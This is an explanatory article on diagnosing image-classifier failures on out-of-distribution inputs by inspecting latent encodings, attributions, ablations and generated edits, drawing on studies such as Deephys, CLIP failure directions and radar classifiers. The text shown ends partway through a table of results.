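# Diagnosing model failures by inspecting how out-of-distribution inputs are encoded

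## How an encoding is used to explain a failure

A neural network first turns its input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers, and its later layers compute the answer from that list. So when a network gives a wrong answer on an input unlike its training data, the list is a sensible place to look for the reason. Researchers have done this with image classifiers, image generators, driving cameras, tissue slides and language models. They take some of their terms from out-of-distribution detection, which tries to flag unusual inputs, and some from attribution, which divides a model's output among the things that produced it.

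### Encoders, encodings and latents

An encoder is the part of a model, or a separate model, that turns an input into a vector, meaning an ordered list of numbers of fixed length. The vector that comes out for one input is the encoding of that input. In an image classifier, which assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes such as "dog" or "truck", the encoder usually comprises every layer except the last. The last layer, or readout, turns the encoding into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, write the encoding of an image x as z = E(x) and the score of a class as a weighted sum:

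score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

Training fixes the weights w in the last stage of a classifier, so only the values z vary from one image to the next. This makes the stage easy to analyze.

The latent space is the set of all vectors that the encoder can produce. If the vectors had three entries, each encoding would be a point in ordinary three-dimensional space. Real encoders produce vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries, but distance and direction mean the same thing there, and training tends to place inputs of the same class close together. Each coordinate of the space is a latent, and so is any other direction that a learning algorithm picks out. When the coordinates are the network's own units, each unit is usually called a neuron and its value an activation.

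A feature is a property of the input that a person can name, such as red colour or a ridged surface. A latent may track one feature, several, or nothing that has a name. Sarkar, Groth and colleagues (2023) used *Deephys*, a tool for viewing the images that most strongly activate each neuron, and found some neurons whose top images had nothing obvious in common. Naming a latent after a feature is a guess, which is easy to forget once the name is in use.

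### Out of distribution, relative to what

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the data that a given model or tool was trained on. For example, a street at night is OOD for a network trained only on daytime driving, but not for one trained on both daytime and nighttime driving.

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) treats training data as draws from a joint distribution P(X, Y), where X is the input and Y its label, and distinguishes two common forms of shift. In semantic shift, the labels change and the input belongs to none of the model's classes, as when a user uploads a selfie to a food classifier. In covariate shift, only the inputs change, so familiar content looks different, as when a classifier of photographs receives a sketch. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts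 as independent, with a bicycle as the unknown category and night-time deployment as the change of appearance. An input can therefore show both shifts, as a bicycle at night would.

What needs explaining depends on the kind of shift. When a model misclassifies a sketch of a dog, the question is why it missed the correct label. When a food classifier is given a selfie, none of its classes is correct, so the question is why it predicted, say, "pancake", and why the score was high.

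### Detection and diagnosis

Diagnosing a failure means explaining why an input produced the output it did. A detector only determines whether the input is unusual, typically by reducing everything to one number and comparing it with a threshold, so even a good detector can leave its user with no idea what went wrong.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many detectors measure something other than whether an input came from a different distribution. Methods that use encodings measure whether the input lands far from the training data in latent space, and methods that use class scores measure whether the model is uncertain about which label to give. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the airplane has whatever property the classifier uses to tell them apart.

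In one experiment, a small network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was given pictures of dogs. The encodings of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats, and a standard distance-based detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Although the detector failed, the overlap is useful for diagnosis. Nothing in training had rewarded the network for telling dogs from cats, so it had not learned to, and the readout receives much the same numbers for both. Conversely, an encoding can be far from all the training data because of latents to which the readout gives almost no weight. The input is then unusual, but the unusual part is unrelated to the error.

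### The procedure

A full diagnosis from an encoding has six steps:

1. Encode the failed input.
2. Find the training examples whose encodings lie nearest to it.
3. Compare each latent with its normal values and list those that differ.
4. Estimate how much each latent contributed to the output.
5. Change the suspect latents, rerun the rest of the model and see whether the output changes.
6. Confirm the explanation by some means other than the encoding.

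The training examples nearest to an input give only a first impression of what the model has confused it with. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that in a space of many dimensions, even the nearest example can be far away. Ordinary distance also counts every latent, including those irrelevant to the class in question. Dietterich and Guyer compared a distance-based novelty score with the simplest alternative, the highest class score. They used a network trained on six classes of small images and measured how well each score flagged images from four other classes. Distance scored 0.597 and the highest class score 0.883, on the same scale from guessing to perfect separation. They attribute the gap to the class score counting only the latents that the classifier uses for that class.

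Judging whether a latent is abnormal requires a record of its normal activation. Sarkar and colleagues divide each neuron's activation by its highest value on in-distribution images, so 0.9 means the neuron is nearly as active as it ever was on those images. Dietterich and Guyer instead compare it with the average over familiar images. By either measure, a latent can be abnormal because its activation is too low, and this may well be more common than one that is too high. In the same six-class experiment, familiar images pushed about 10 latents above an activation of 1, while images of new classes pushed only about 6 above it. Dietterich and Guyer suggest that a network learns detectors for what its training classes contain, and a new kind of object activates fewer of them. Sarkar and colleagues rank the latents for individual images from most to least active, which puts the least active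 ones at the bottom of the list, where they are easy to miss.

### Attribution

An attribution is an estimate of how much one latent's value contributed to a particular output. The simplest formula is activation times gradient:

contribution of latent j = zⱼ × (∂score/∂zⱼ)

The gradient, ∂score/∂zⱼ, is the rate at which the score changes when the latent changes slightly. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show why the gradient must be multiplied by the latent's value, using an example in which final capital equals 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more to the final capital if it goes into the second investment. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, $105,000 of the final $115,000 came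 from the first. Multiplying each gradient by the amount invested gives these contributions. A diagnosis uses the same product because it has to explain a score the model has already produced.

Ablation estimates a latent's contribution by setting the latent to zero or to its average value, rerunning the rest of the model, and measuring the change in score. Ancona and colleagues proved that ablation with zero as the replacement value agrees with activation times gradient and several related methods when the model is linear, but that these methods cannot agree on every group of inputs when the model is nonlinear.

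*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), gives an example in which the gradient formula fails badly. Let the output be 1 − e^(−5x). Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 0.993, but the curve is nearly flat by x = 1, where its gradient is 0.034. Activation times gradient therefore credits x with only 0.034 of the increase. The usual repair, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a starting value to the actual value and multiplies by the difference between them. Starting from 0, it gives x the full 0.993. The survey mainly covers attributions to inputs such as pixels, but it includes a version for neurons inside the network, called conductance, whose values across a layer also add up to the total change in output.

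Each of these methods compares a latent's actual value with a baseline, a value that stands for the latent's absence. The choice of baseline is explicit in ablation but hidden in activation times gradient, where multiplying by zⱼ amounts to measuring from zero.

### An invented example

The classifier and numbers in this example are invented, but a real classifier in Sarkar and colleagues' study made a similar mistake when it labelled a drawing of brain coral "wool". Suppose a photograph classifier has an encoder with three latents, which a reliable source has named ridged texture, colour and outline. The readout computes a single score, "wool" minus "coral", so a positive score means wool and a negative score means coral. The classifier labels a photograph of coral correctly but labels a drawing of the same coral "wool".

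| Latent | Weight | Photo | Drawing | Contribution in the drawing, from zero | Contribution in the drawing, from the photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridged texture | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | +1.8 | +0.6 |
| Colour | −1.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | +3.0 |
| Outline | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Score or total | | −2.2 (coral) | +1.4 (wool) | +1.4 | +3.6 |

With zero as the baseline, the texture is the cause, because it contributes 1.8, more than the whole score, while the colour contributes nothing. The ranking reverses when the photograph is the baseline. The score is 3.6 higher for the drawing than for the photograph, and the missing colour accounts for 3.0 of that difference.

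Both columns are arithmetically correct, but they explain different things. Sarpong and Commey make the same point about the choice of baseline in general, and report that changing from a zero baseline to an average one can reverse the sign of most attributions for the same model and input. The zero column shows what in this encoding favours wool, while the photograph column shows why the result is wool now when the same object gave coral before. Someone investigating an OOD failure nearly always wants the second explanation, which the zero baseline cannot provide. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) notes that an input whose value is zero gets no attribution when measured from zero, because the multiplier is also zero. A latent that has gone silent therefore never appears in the zero column.

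The standard advice on baselines does not help here either. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), the original paper on integrated gradients, recommends a baseline whose score is close to zero. In the invented example, the all-zero encoding has a score of exactly zero, but using it as the baseline still misses the colour.

The ideal baseline would be the same input without the thing that makes it unusual. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proves that, for medical data, if the baseline is the same case with only the disease removed, integrated gradients assigns credit only to the parts that the disease affected. It also proves a bound on the error that tightens as an approximate baseline gets closer to the ideal one. Such a baseline is rarely available for an OOD input, so researchers use substitutes, such as the nearest training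 example of the correct class, which may be far from the input, or an average over familiar images, which may not resemble any real image.

Dietterich and Guyer used an average as the baseline, and their result resembles the coral example. They trained a network on eight classes of object, showed it 857 images of seven other classes, and compared each latent's contribution with its mean contribution on familiar images. For the image with the lowest top score, the latents that normally respond to the object and count in favour of the class fell short by 6.2 points in total. Latents that normally stay low when the object is present, and count against the class, accounted for another 1.1 points, and everything else for about 0.2. More than four fifths of the drop therefore came from missing familiar features. The first group of latents also explained virtually all of the variation across the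 other images. The experiment explains a low score rather than a wrong answer, but it shows that absence can dominate an attribution in a real network when the baseline allows absence to count.

### Changing latents and confirming the result

An attribution is a calculation about the model, and the obvious next step is to intervene. In the invented example, one can edit either encoding and rerun the readout.

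| Edit | New score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing, texture set to 0 | −0.4 | Coral |
| Drawing, colour restored to 2.0 | −1.6 | Coral |
| Drawing, texture set to the photo's 1.0 | +0.8 | Wool |
| Photo, colour set to 0 | +0.8 | Wool |
| Photo, texture raised to 1.5 | −1.6 | Coral |

Removing the texture corrects the answer, and so does restoring the colour. A researcher who suspected one of these features and tested only that one would report it as the confirmed cause. Neither test singles out one cause, because the drawing's score is only 1.4 above the boundary, and any edit that lowers it by more than 1.4 will correct the answer. The size of the edit also matters, since setting the texture to zero corrects the answer but setting it to the photograph's normal value does not.

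Running the edits in the other direction is more informative. Removing the colour from the photograph is enough to produce the error, but adding the drawing's extra texture is not. This favours the missing colour as the change that explains the error on the drawing. Texture still matters, because an encoding with neither colour nor texture scores −0.4 and is classified as coral. The error requires both ridges and a lack of colour, so a report that names only one is incomplete.

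In a real network, an edited encoding may also be one that no actual input would produce, so the response of any later layers may be little evidence of how they normally behave. Sarpong and Commey describe the same objection to deleting pixels, which is that the output may drop because the altered input is unusual, even if the deleted pixels didn't matter. One published remedy is to retrain the model on data with those parts removed. This controls for the unusual input, but it takes a lot of computation and tests a new model instead of the one that failed.

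The last step is to confirm the explanation by other means, and a fresh set of real inputs is often the simplest. If the model classifies coral as wool because colour is missing, it should also classify greyscale photographs of coral as wool, and coloured drawings of coral as coral. Both predictions could fail. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) ran a check of this kind in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They trained a classifier on birds that all appeared against sky and dogs that all appeared against bamboo. This made the background a spurious feature, one that goes with the right answer in training without determining it. Attribution methods highlighted the background, but the model's behaviour provided better and, I think, decisive evidence. When given pictures of sky and bamboo with no animal in them, the classifier still sorted 97 percent of them correctly.

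Inspecting attributions is not a substitute for such a test. Adebayo and colleagues found that, in some settings, a model's attributions for OOD images looked much like those from a model trained on such images. They also asked 54 people to judge whether a classifier was fit for sale. Participants relied mainly on whether its predictions were right, even though they were shown the attributions.

### Three things that can be out of distribution

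The invented example assumed that the names of the latents were reliable. In practice a diagnosis involves up to three components, each with its own training data, and an input can be OOD for any of them:

- **The model under test.** This is the failure that needs explaining.
- **The encoder whose latent space the researcher inspects.** It may be part of the model under test, or a separate network with different training data. If it never learned to represent the property that matters, the encoding will not contain it, just as the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks had little in its encodings to separate dogs from cats.
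- **The tool that names the latents.** Its names come from particular examples, and they may not hold for other kinds of input.

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) show in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* how naming the features in an encoding can become uncertain. They trained sparse autoencoders, which represent activations using a few latents from a large set, on a classifier's activations for ordinary photographs. To name each latent, they collected the 25 training photographs that activated it most and used a vision-language model to describe what the photographs had in common. They then had a model judge whether the names of the most active latents fitted new images. The names fitted OOD images less often than familiar ones, both for new content and for familiar content with a changed appearance, and the gap was wider in later layers.

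That result has two possible explanations. The classifier may have responded to an unfamiliar image as if it contained, say, a spider's web, in which case the mismatch helps to explain an error. Or the latent may always have responded to thin crossing lines, which in the training photographs happened to be webs, in which case the mismatch comes from a label that was too narrow from the start. The agreement scores do not distinguish between these explanations, and the authors advise reading the pattern across layers "diagnostically rather than causally".

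The same doubt applies to the coral. Suppose the latent named "colour" responds to the blue cast of underwater photographs. Its value for the drawing would still be zero, the attribution would still be 3.0, and restoring the latent to 2.0 would still correct the answer. To discover that the name was wrong, someone would have to colour the drawing pink, encode it again and find the latent still at zero.

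## Drawings shown to a classifier trained on photographs

The drawing of brain coral that a real classifier labelled "wool" comes from ImageNet Sketch, a set of drawings covering the same 1,000 categories as ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. Sarkar and colleagues gave these drawings to ResNet18, a fairly small image classifier trained only on the photographs. Their tool, Deephys, shows which neurons are most active when the classifier gets a drawing wrong. The 2023 study is an early attempt to explain OOD failures neuron by neuron, though it doesn't quite reach an explanation.

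### What Deephys displays

Deephys can read any layer, but the study uses the last one before the readout, which in ResNet18 has 512 neurons. The user supplies the activations, class scores, images and labels for two datasets, here the photographs and the drawings. Deephys keeps only positive activations and divides each by the neuron's highest activation on any photograph. Without this step, a neuron that often reaches 20 would rank above one that never exceeds 2, even when the first was only weakly active and the second was at its peak. For a chosen drawing, Deephys lists the neurons from most to least active. Next to each neuron, it shows the photographs and drawings that activate it most, from which the user infers what it detects.

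Deephys also reports an activation ratio for each neuron, which is its highest activation on any drawing divided by its highest on any photograph. The ratio was 86.6 percent for neuron 15, whose top photographs show ancient buildings, 81.6 percent for neuron 30 (hourglasses and similar shapes) and 61.4 percent for neuron 7 (birds and other animals in water). The top drawings for these neurons showed much the same things as the top photographs, so the neurons apparently don't need colour. But each ratio compares only two images, so a neuron could have a high ratio and still fail to activate on nearly every drawing of the thing it is supposed to detect.

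### Coral as wool, a ball as honeycomb

For the coral drawing, the most active neurons were 185, 477 and 86, and the photographs that activate them most look like wool. The classifier labelled a drawing of a soccer ball "honeycomb". The most active neurons for that drawing were 307, 243 and 300, and the photographs that activate them most look like honeycomb. Both mistakes make some visual sense, because brain coral has winding parallel ridges, much like yarn, and many of the panels on a soccer ball are hexagons.

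Neuron 243 appeared again in a test on photographs repainted in the styles of various artworks. The same classifier labelled a repainted bottle cap "honeycomb", with neuron 243 at 65 percent of its maximum on photographs and the next two neurons at about 55 percent. Neuron 243 led to the same wrong label in two kinds of unfamiliar image, which is some evidence that the reading is right.

Neuron 300 is harder to interpret. It is among the three most active neurons for the soccer ball and also for doormats that the classifier confuses with mazes. Since it is active for honeycomb too, it may respond to any repeating pattern of lines, in which case "honeycomb" is too narrow a name for it. Neuron 320 is in the top three both for mazes labelled "doormat" and for doormats labelled "maze". It may well explain why the classifier confuses the two, but it can't explain the direction of each error.

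In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn. They found that convolutional networks, the family ResNet18 belongs to, rely mainly on local shape, contrary to a well-known hypothesis that they favour texture over shape. The edges of a hexagon are local shape, so it may be wrong to call all of this texture. Photographs of honeycomb contain both the hexagons and the waxy surface, so the top photographs can't show which of them is needed to activate the neuron.

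### Digits in the wrong colours

In the same study, Sarkar and colleagues ran an experiment in which they knew the spurious feature in advance. They gave each digit in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, its own colour, so that a network could learn to classify digits by colour and ignore their shape. They trained a small network with 50 neurons in its last encoding, then tested it on digits in other colours.

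Neurons 2 and 34 look the same on the training data, since pink fives activate both of them most. They responded differently when the experimenters kept the same colours but assigned them to different digits. Neuron 2 still tracked the shape, with an activation ratio of 71.3 percent. Neuron 34 followed the colour to other digits, with a ratio of 83.5 percent, and so did neuron 4, which had preferred green zeros, with 91 percent. The training images could not have revealed this difference, because every five in them was pink. The OOD images exposed a failure and also showed what the neurons had been tracking.

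Looking at neurons one at a time is slow, so the study adds two scores for summarizing a whole dataset. Both start from a neuron's average activation in each category. The novelty score takes the highest of these averages:

novelty = highest category average on familiar images − highest category average on new images

Sarkar and colleagues keep only the positive values. The spuriousness score asks whether the neuron still prefers the same categories:

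spuriousness = 1 − |ρ|

Here ρ is the Spearman correlation, which compares the neuron's ranking of the categories on familiar images with its ranking on new ones. It is 1 when the two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

| Test digits | Novelty | Spuriousness |
|---|---|---|
| Same colours, assigned to different digits | Low | High |
| A new set of colours | High | Medium |
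| Original colours, all shifted slightly | Low | Low |

The scores behave sensibly here, but they measure less than their names suggest. Novelty measures a drop in activation. Neuron 21, which tracks dark yellow, reached 83.6 percent of its usual maximum where that colour was still present and only 23.4 percent on the new colours. The score reflects the loss of dark yellow but not what replaced it. Spuriousness has two problems. If a neuron's preferences reversed completely, ρ would be −1 and the score would be zero, as if nothing had changed. And if a neuron barely responds to the new images, the order of its responses across categories may be more or less random, which gives it a high score even though it isn't responding to any spurious feature.

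ImageNet Sketch had medium novelty and high spuriousness on ResNet18. Sarkar and colleagues attribute this to the drawings lacking colour but keeping misleading shapes and textures. They may be right, but activations that had merely become less orderly would give the same scores.

Low scores can be useful too. CIFAR-10.2 is a second collection of images for the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Classifiers do about 10 percent worse on it for no obvious reason. Both scores were low, and the neurons responded to the same things as before. Sarkar and colleagues found that many of the images the classifier confused, such as planes and dogs, were mislabelled or hard to recognize, so some of the trouble was in the dataset rather than the encoding.

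### The missing ablation

Sarkar and colleagues did not ablate any neurons, in the coral case or any other. They showed that neurons 185, 477 and 86 were active when the classifier answered "wool", but not that the answer depended on them.

The ranking also leaves out the readout's weights. A neuron at 60 percent of its maximum adds nothing to the "wool" score if its weight for wool is zero, and lowers the score if the weight is negative. A neuron whose top photographs show wool probably has a positive weight for wool, so the interpretation is plausible. But the error depends on how much more each neuron adds to "wool" than to "brain coral". The missing colour may matter too, and the ranking would not show it.

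The classifier's weights are easy to include. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) start from the same kind of encoding and multiply each neuron's activation by its weight for a class. They then extract the main directions in which these products vary among the training photographs of the class. Each direction makes its own contribution to the class score. For "hummingbird", one direction tracked bird feeders, which appear in many of the training photographs. A researcher inspected ten directions for every ImageNet class in about 13 hours, and a second person checked the ones marked as spurious. They identified 322 spurious directions in 233 of the 1,000 classes.

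They then ran the two tests that the coral case lacks. First, they collected real photographs of feeders with no hummingbird in them, and four different ImageNet classifiers labelled these "hummingbird", even when there were bees on the feeder, although "bee" is one of the classes. Second, they removed only the positive contribution of the spurious directions from the class score. The classifiers then depended much less on the spurious features, and their ordinary accuracy hardly changed.

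Both tests would also work on the coral drawing. One could set neurons 185, 477 and 86 to the values they normally have for photographs of coral and see whether the answer changes. One could also draw a page of winding parallel lines that depicts neither coral nor wool. If the classifier calls that "wool" too, the lines alone are enough to produce the answer. The directions might be harder to name than they were for Neuhaus and colleagues, who found theirs in a network trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input, because such networks tend to have features that people recognize more easily.

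### Failure directions in CLIP's latent space

Even a confirmed explanation of one misclassified drawing would not show whether the error was a one-off. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) use the latent space of a different model, CLIP, to look for patterns across many errors. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, trained on captioned pictures to place an image and a matching description close together.

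The method needs labelled images that the classifier did not train on. For each class, Jain and colleagues sort these into the ones the classifier got right and the ones it got wrong, and encode them all with CLIP. They then fit a linear support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that finds the flat boundary separating two groups with the widest margin. For an image with CLIP encoding x, the SVM computes

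h(x) = w·x + b

A positive value predicts that the original classifier will be right about the image, and a negative value that it will be wrong. The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary, so it gives the direction in CLIP's space along which images go from hard to easy. If the errors have nothing in common, no such boundary will work on held-out images, so the SVM's accuracy on those images measures how consistent the failure is.

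CLIP also encodes text, so Jain and colleagues can describe the direction in words. They take a neutral caption, such as "a photo of a person", and many captions that are more specific, such as "a photo of a man who has a mustache". They subtract the neutral caption's encoding from each specific caption's encoding so that only the added detail remains, then find the detail that lies furthest in the direction of the errors.

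Their main test uses CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. They trained a classifier to tell old faces from young ones, using a subset with four times as many old men as old women and four times as many young women as young men. This made gender a spurious feature for age. Old women and young men made up 33 percent of the test images but 89 percent of those the SVMs flagged as likely errors. The classifier's own confidence identified these two groups less reliably.

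The captions were roughly right. For old faces, the caption furthest toward the errors was "a photo of a young woman who has an oval face", and for young faces it was "a photo of a man who has no beard". Both mention gender, but "young" is an odd word for a group of old women, and it may reflect the classifier's wrong answer as much as the cause of the error. The method can also only choose from the captions it is given, which in this experiment came from CelebA's own list of attributes, including gender. If the cause had been missing from that list, the method would have chosen the closest caption available.

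To test whether the direction was useful, Jain and colleagues retrained the classifier with double weight on every training image that the SVMs flagged. For comparison, they did the same using the true group labels, which a real investigator wouldn't have.

| Accuracy on | Original | Double weight on flagged images | Double weight on the true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | 56.8% | 59.0% | 60.0% |
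| Old women | 54.2% | 56.8% | 56.9% |
| Young women | 91.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Old men | 90.4% | 90.1% | 87.2% |

The SVMs did nearly as well as the true labels, so they had found the right images. But the improvement was small. Even with the true labels, a gap of about 30 points remained between the groups, so knowing which group the model failed on was far from enough to fix the failure.

The method also works when errors come from too few training examples rather than a spurious feature. In another experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a classifier to sort images into 20 broad categories, such as aquatic mammals, after removing three quarters of the training images of one member of each category, such as beavers. The top caption for the errors named the underrepresented member in 80 percent of the categories.

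Results are harder to judge when nobody deliberately introduced the cause of the failures. Among chest X-rays without fluid around the lungs, 60 percent of the images the SVM flagged were taken from front to back, compared with 38 percent of the whole class. Jain and colleagues suggest that the classifier may rely on the patient's position. But front-to-back images are also blurrier, and hospitals often take them because the patient is too ill to stand, so the SVM's direction could reflect position, blur or illness.

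### The model's own encoder or a borrowed one

Jain and colleagues also tried fitting the SVM to the age classifier's own last encoding instead of CLIP's, and it worked badly. The SVM's ranking of the images closely followed the classifier's confidence, which is available without an SVM. The SVM also predicted that the classifier would be right about every training image, so it could not pick out any for extra weight. Features from Inception, a network trained on ImageNet photographs without any text, did almost as well as CLIP's. The advantage therefore comes mainly from using an encoder that was not trained on the classifier's dataset, and language adds only the captions.

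Jain and colleagues attribute the result to memorization. A network that fits its training data perfectly may have memorized its few old women one by one, so that their encodings look nothing like those of old women it has never seen. There is also a simpler reason to expect the result. A two-class readout outputs "old" when a weighted sum of the latents exceeds a threshold. Among faces that really are old, the correct answers lie on one side of that boundary and the errors on the other. A linear classifier trained to separate correct answers from errors in this space will therefore tend to learn the readout's boundary, and distance from that boundary is the model's confidence.

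If that is the reason, the finding counts against fitting a linear error detector to a model's last encoding, but not against examining the individual latents in it, as Deephys does.

*Domino* (2022) supports the same conclusion. It groups a model's errors by clustering their encodings, and tests this method on 1,235 artificial cases where the group the model fails on is known. Each encoder was scored by how many of the top ten images in a discovered group belonged to the true one. On natural images, CLIP and another general-purpose encoder beat the failing model's own encoding by nearly 15 percentage points, but the gap was much smaller when the cause was a spurious correlation. On chest X-rays, too, the model's own encoding was competitive for spurious correlations, but it came last for rare subgroups and for wrong labels. This makes sense because a model that relies on a spurious feature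 has to encode it, whereas a model that has hardly ever seen some kind of image has had little pressure in training to encode what sets it apart.

Borrowing another model's encoder has become the norm in research on groups of errors. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) describes it as generally accepted practice and uses CLIP for its main experiments. *HiBug2* (2025) raises one of the two main objections, that CLIP's latent space entangles properties, which makes it difficult to group images by the attribute that matters for a particular task.

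The other problem, which seems to me more serious, is that a borrowed encoder may find a property that the failing model never used. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) explained the errors of an ordinary classifier using features from a second one, trained to resist small malicious changes to its input. The ordinary classifier got 31 percent of purses wrong overall, but 42 percent of those that scored low on a feature that seemed to track buckles. Singla and colleagues say that such features may be attributes of the data and not part of the model's own representation, and they call the analysis correlational. Purses without a visible buckle might also be softer, or photographed from behind, and the classifier might be reacting to that.

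In *LADDER*, Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024) try to get the benefits of both encoders. They learn a mapping from the failing model's encoding into a space shared with text, then subtract the average mapped encoding of the incorrectly classified images from that of the correctly classified ones. Sentences that match the difference describe what the correct images have and the errors lack, and a language model uses these sentences to propose causes. For a classifier that detects collapsed lungs, the method pointed to chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat the condition. Accuracy was about 98 percent on patients with tubes and 31 percent on those without.

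That gap is very large, but the test is not fully independent because LADDER uses the failing model's own mapped encoding to decide which images have the attribute. The sorting may therefore partly reflect the model's confidence. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that their method inherits the biases of CLIP and of the language model.

The choice of encoder depends on what needs explaining. The cause of ResNet18's output "wool" must have passed through ResNet18's own encoding, because its readout has no other input. A separate encoder, such as CLIP, is better at showing which other images fail in the same way, but any pattern it finds is a hypothesis about the classifier until someone tests it on the classifier. It also needs examples of similar failures. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) reports that Domino, when run on data like the training set, could not discover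 errors caused by a shift in distribution, since none of the images showed them. Someone would need many labelled drawings before CLIP could help explain the coral error, and even then the top caption might be "a drawing of coral", which is true but explains very little.

### Editing generated images

Grouping errors reveals only correlations, so some researchers use image generators to change one thing in a picture and see whether the classifier's answer changes. Both of the following methods use StyleGAN, a generator that builds each image from several thousand numbers, called channels. Many channels control something visible, such as eyebrow shape or lighting.

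Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) describe a method called Detect in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*. Detect generates a face, uses gradients to find the channels the classifier's score is most sensitive to, and changes them one at a time. If a change lowers the score by more than 40 percent, a vision-language model compares the two images and labels the change as relevant or irrelevant to the task. For a classifier that detects eyeglasses, a change to the glasses is relevant, but Detect counts a change to the eyebrows as spurious if it lowers the score that much.

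Chen and colleagues compared two eyeglasses classifiers, a ResNet50 trained in full on the task and a vision transformer whose pretrained encoder they left unchanged. Both were more than 99 percent accurate on real photographs, but of the channels that strongly affected the score, 65 percent were relevant for the ResNet50 and only 41 percent for the transformer. The ResNet50's spurious channels mostly controlled details such as eyebrow height and clothing, while the transformer's more often controlled lighting or the width of the face.

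They also retrained the ResNet50's readout on a mixture of real and edited images. Its accuracy on held-out edited images rose from 93.5 to 100 percent, and its accuracy on real photographs stayed the same. The held-out images came from the same generator and got their labels from the same vision-language model as the retraining images, so this result doesn't show that the classifier would do better on unusual photographs of real people.

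*Unsupervised Model Diagnosis* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) searches for the harmful edit directly. The method adjusts StyleGAN's channels until the classifier's answer changes, under three restrictions: CLIP must still assign the image to its original class, the image must keep its overall structure, and the edit must be small. CLIP then compares the images from before and after the edit with a list of words to name what changed. The first restriction proved essential, because without it the search changed a gender classifier's answer by changing the person's gender.

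To check the method, Wang and colleagues trained classifiers with known flaws. One learned gender from 10,000 smiling men and 10,000 unsmiling women, with only 100 exceptions for each, and the method correctly ranked "smiling" first. It also ranked "lipstick" first for an eyeglasses classifier biased with lipstick. For an age classifier biased with bangs, it ranked "brown hair" first and "bangs" second. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a correlation already in CelebA, where 85.82 percent of the faces with brown hair are labelled young. But most faces in CelebA are labelled young whatever their hair colour, so the figure alone is weak evidence for their explanation. Training another classifier with hair colour balanced across the ages would have shown whether the correlation was the cause.

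Because these edits intervene on the input, they are stronger evidence than a list of active neurons. However, they can isolate an attribute only as well as the generator does. Chen and colleagues cite a score of 0.75 for how well StyleGAN's channels separate attributes, and they ignore small side effects when an edit clearly changes something relevant. An edit that adds glasses may also darken the skin around the eyes, and the classifier could be responding to either change.

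A bigger limitation for OOD failures is that both methods, in these experiments, start from generated images rather than from the input that failed. The generator learned from photographs much like the classifier's training data, so the methods reveal weaknesses near familiar images. A generator trained on photographs of coral could not reproduce the drawing, and its nearest match would probably include the colour that the drawing lacks. Researchers could still use it to test the suspicion about colour by gradually removing the colour from a generated photograph of coral and recording whether the score for "wool" overtakes the score for "brain coral".

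## Radar images and whether distance in latent space predicts error

The simplest property of an encoding to measure is its distance from the encodings of the training data. This takes no labels, generated images or second model, so a large distance would be a convenient warning that the answer is probably wrong. Chemists already use latent distance to estimate uncertainty. *ElemeNet* (2026), which presents machine-learning models for molecules, describes the practice as widespread but notes that the distance doesn't indicate how large an error to expect.

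*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) used radar images to test whether the inputs that land far away in latent space are the ones a classifier gets wrong. The connection was weak.

### Training on simulations, testing on real radar

Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture of the ground from echoes that a moving antenna collects. Real images are expensive, so researchers would like to train classifiers on simulated ones. Rainey and colleagues used a public collection of 1,345 simulated images of ten classes of target, each paired with a real image of the same target under matching conditions. The simulated images have plainer backgrounds than the real ones.

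Rainey and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on 806 of the simulated images, each copy with different random starting weights. During training, they added so much random noise to the images that the noisy images look like neither the simulated nor the measured ones. The classifiers scored 11 to 26 percent on a subset of the measured images when trained without the noise, and 73 to 92 percent when trained with it. The researchers chose the noise level that worked best on that subset, so the measured images had some influence on training.

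The encoding is the vector of 256 numbers just before the readout. Rainey and colleagues scaled each encoding to length 1 and measured its distance to the nearest encoding of a noisy simulated image. They set a threshold at the distance that 1 percent of the noisy images exceed, and counted anything beyond it as an outlier. They examined four of the classifiers, A to D, which span the range of accuracy on measured images.

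| Model | Images | Share that are outliers | Accuracy on outliers | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Simulated, no noise | 66.2% | 98.2% | 98.9% |
| A | Measured | 30.2% | 52.2% | 76.3% |
| B | Simulated, no noise | 92.0% | 91.7% | 83.2% |
| B | Measured | 30.3% | 68.6% | 84.7% |
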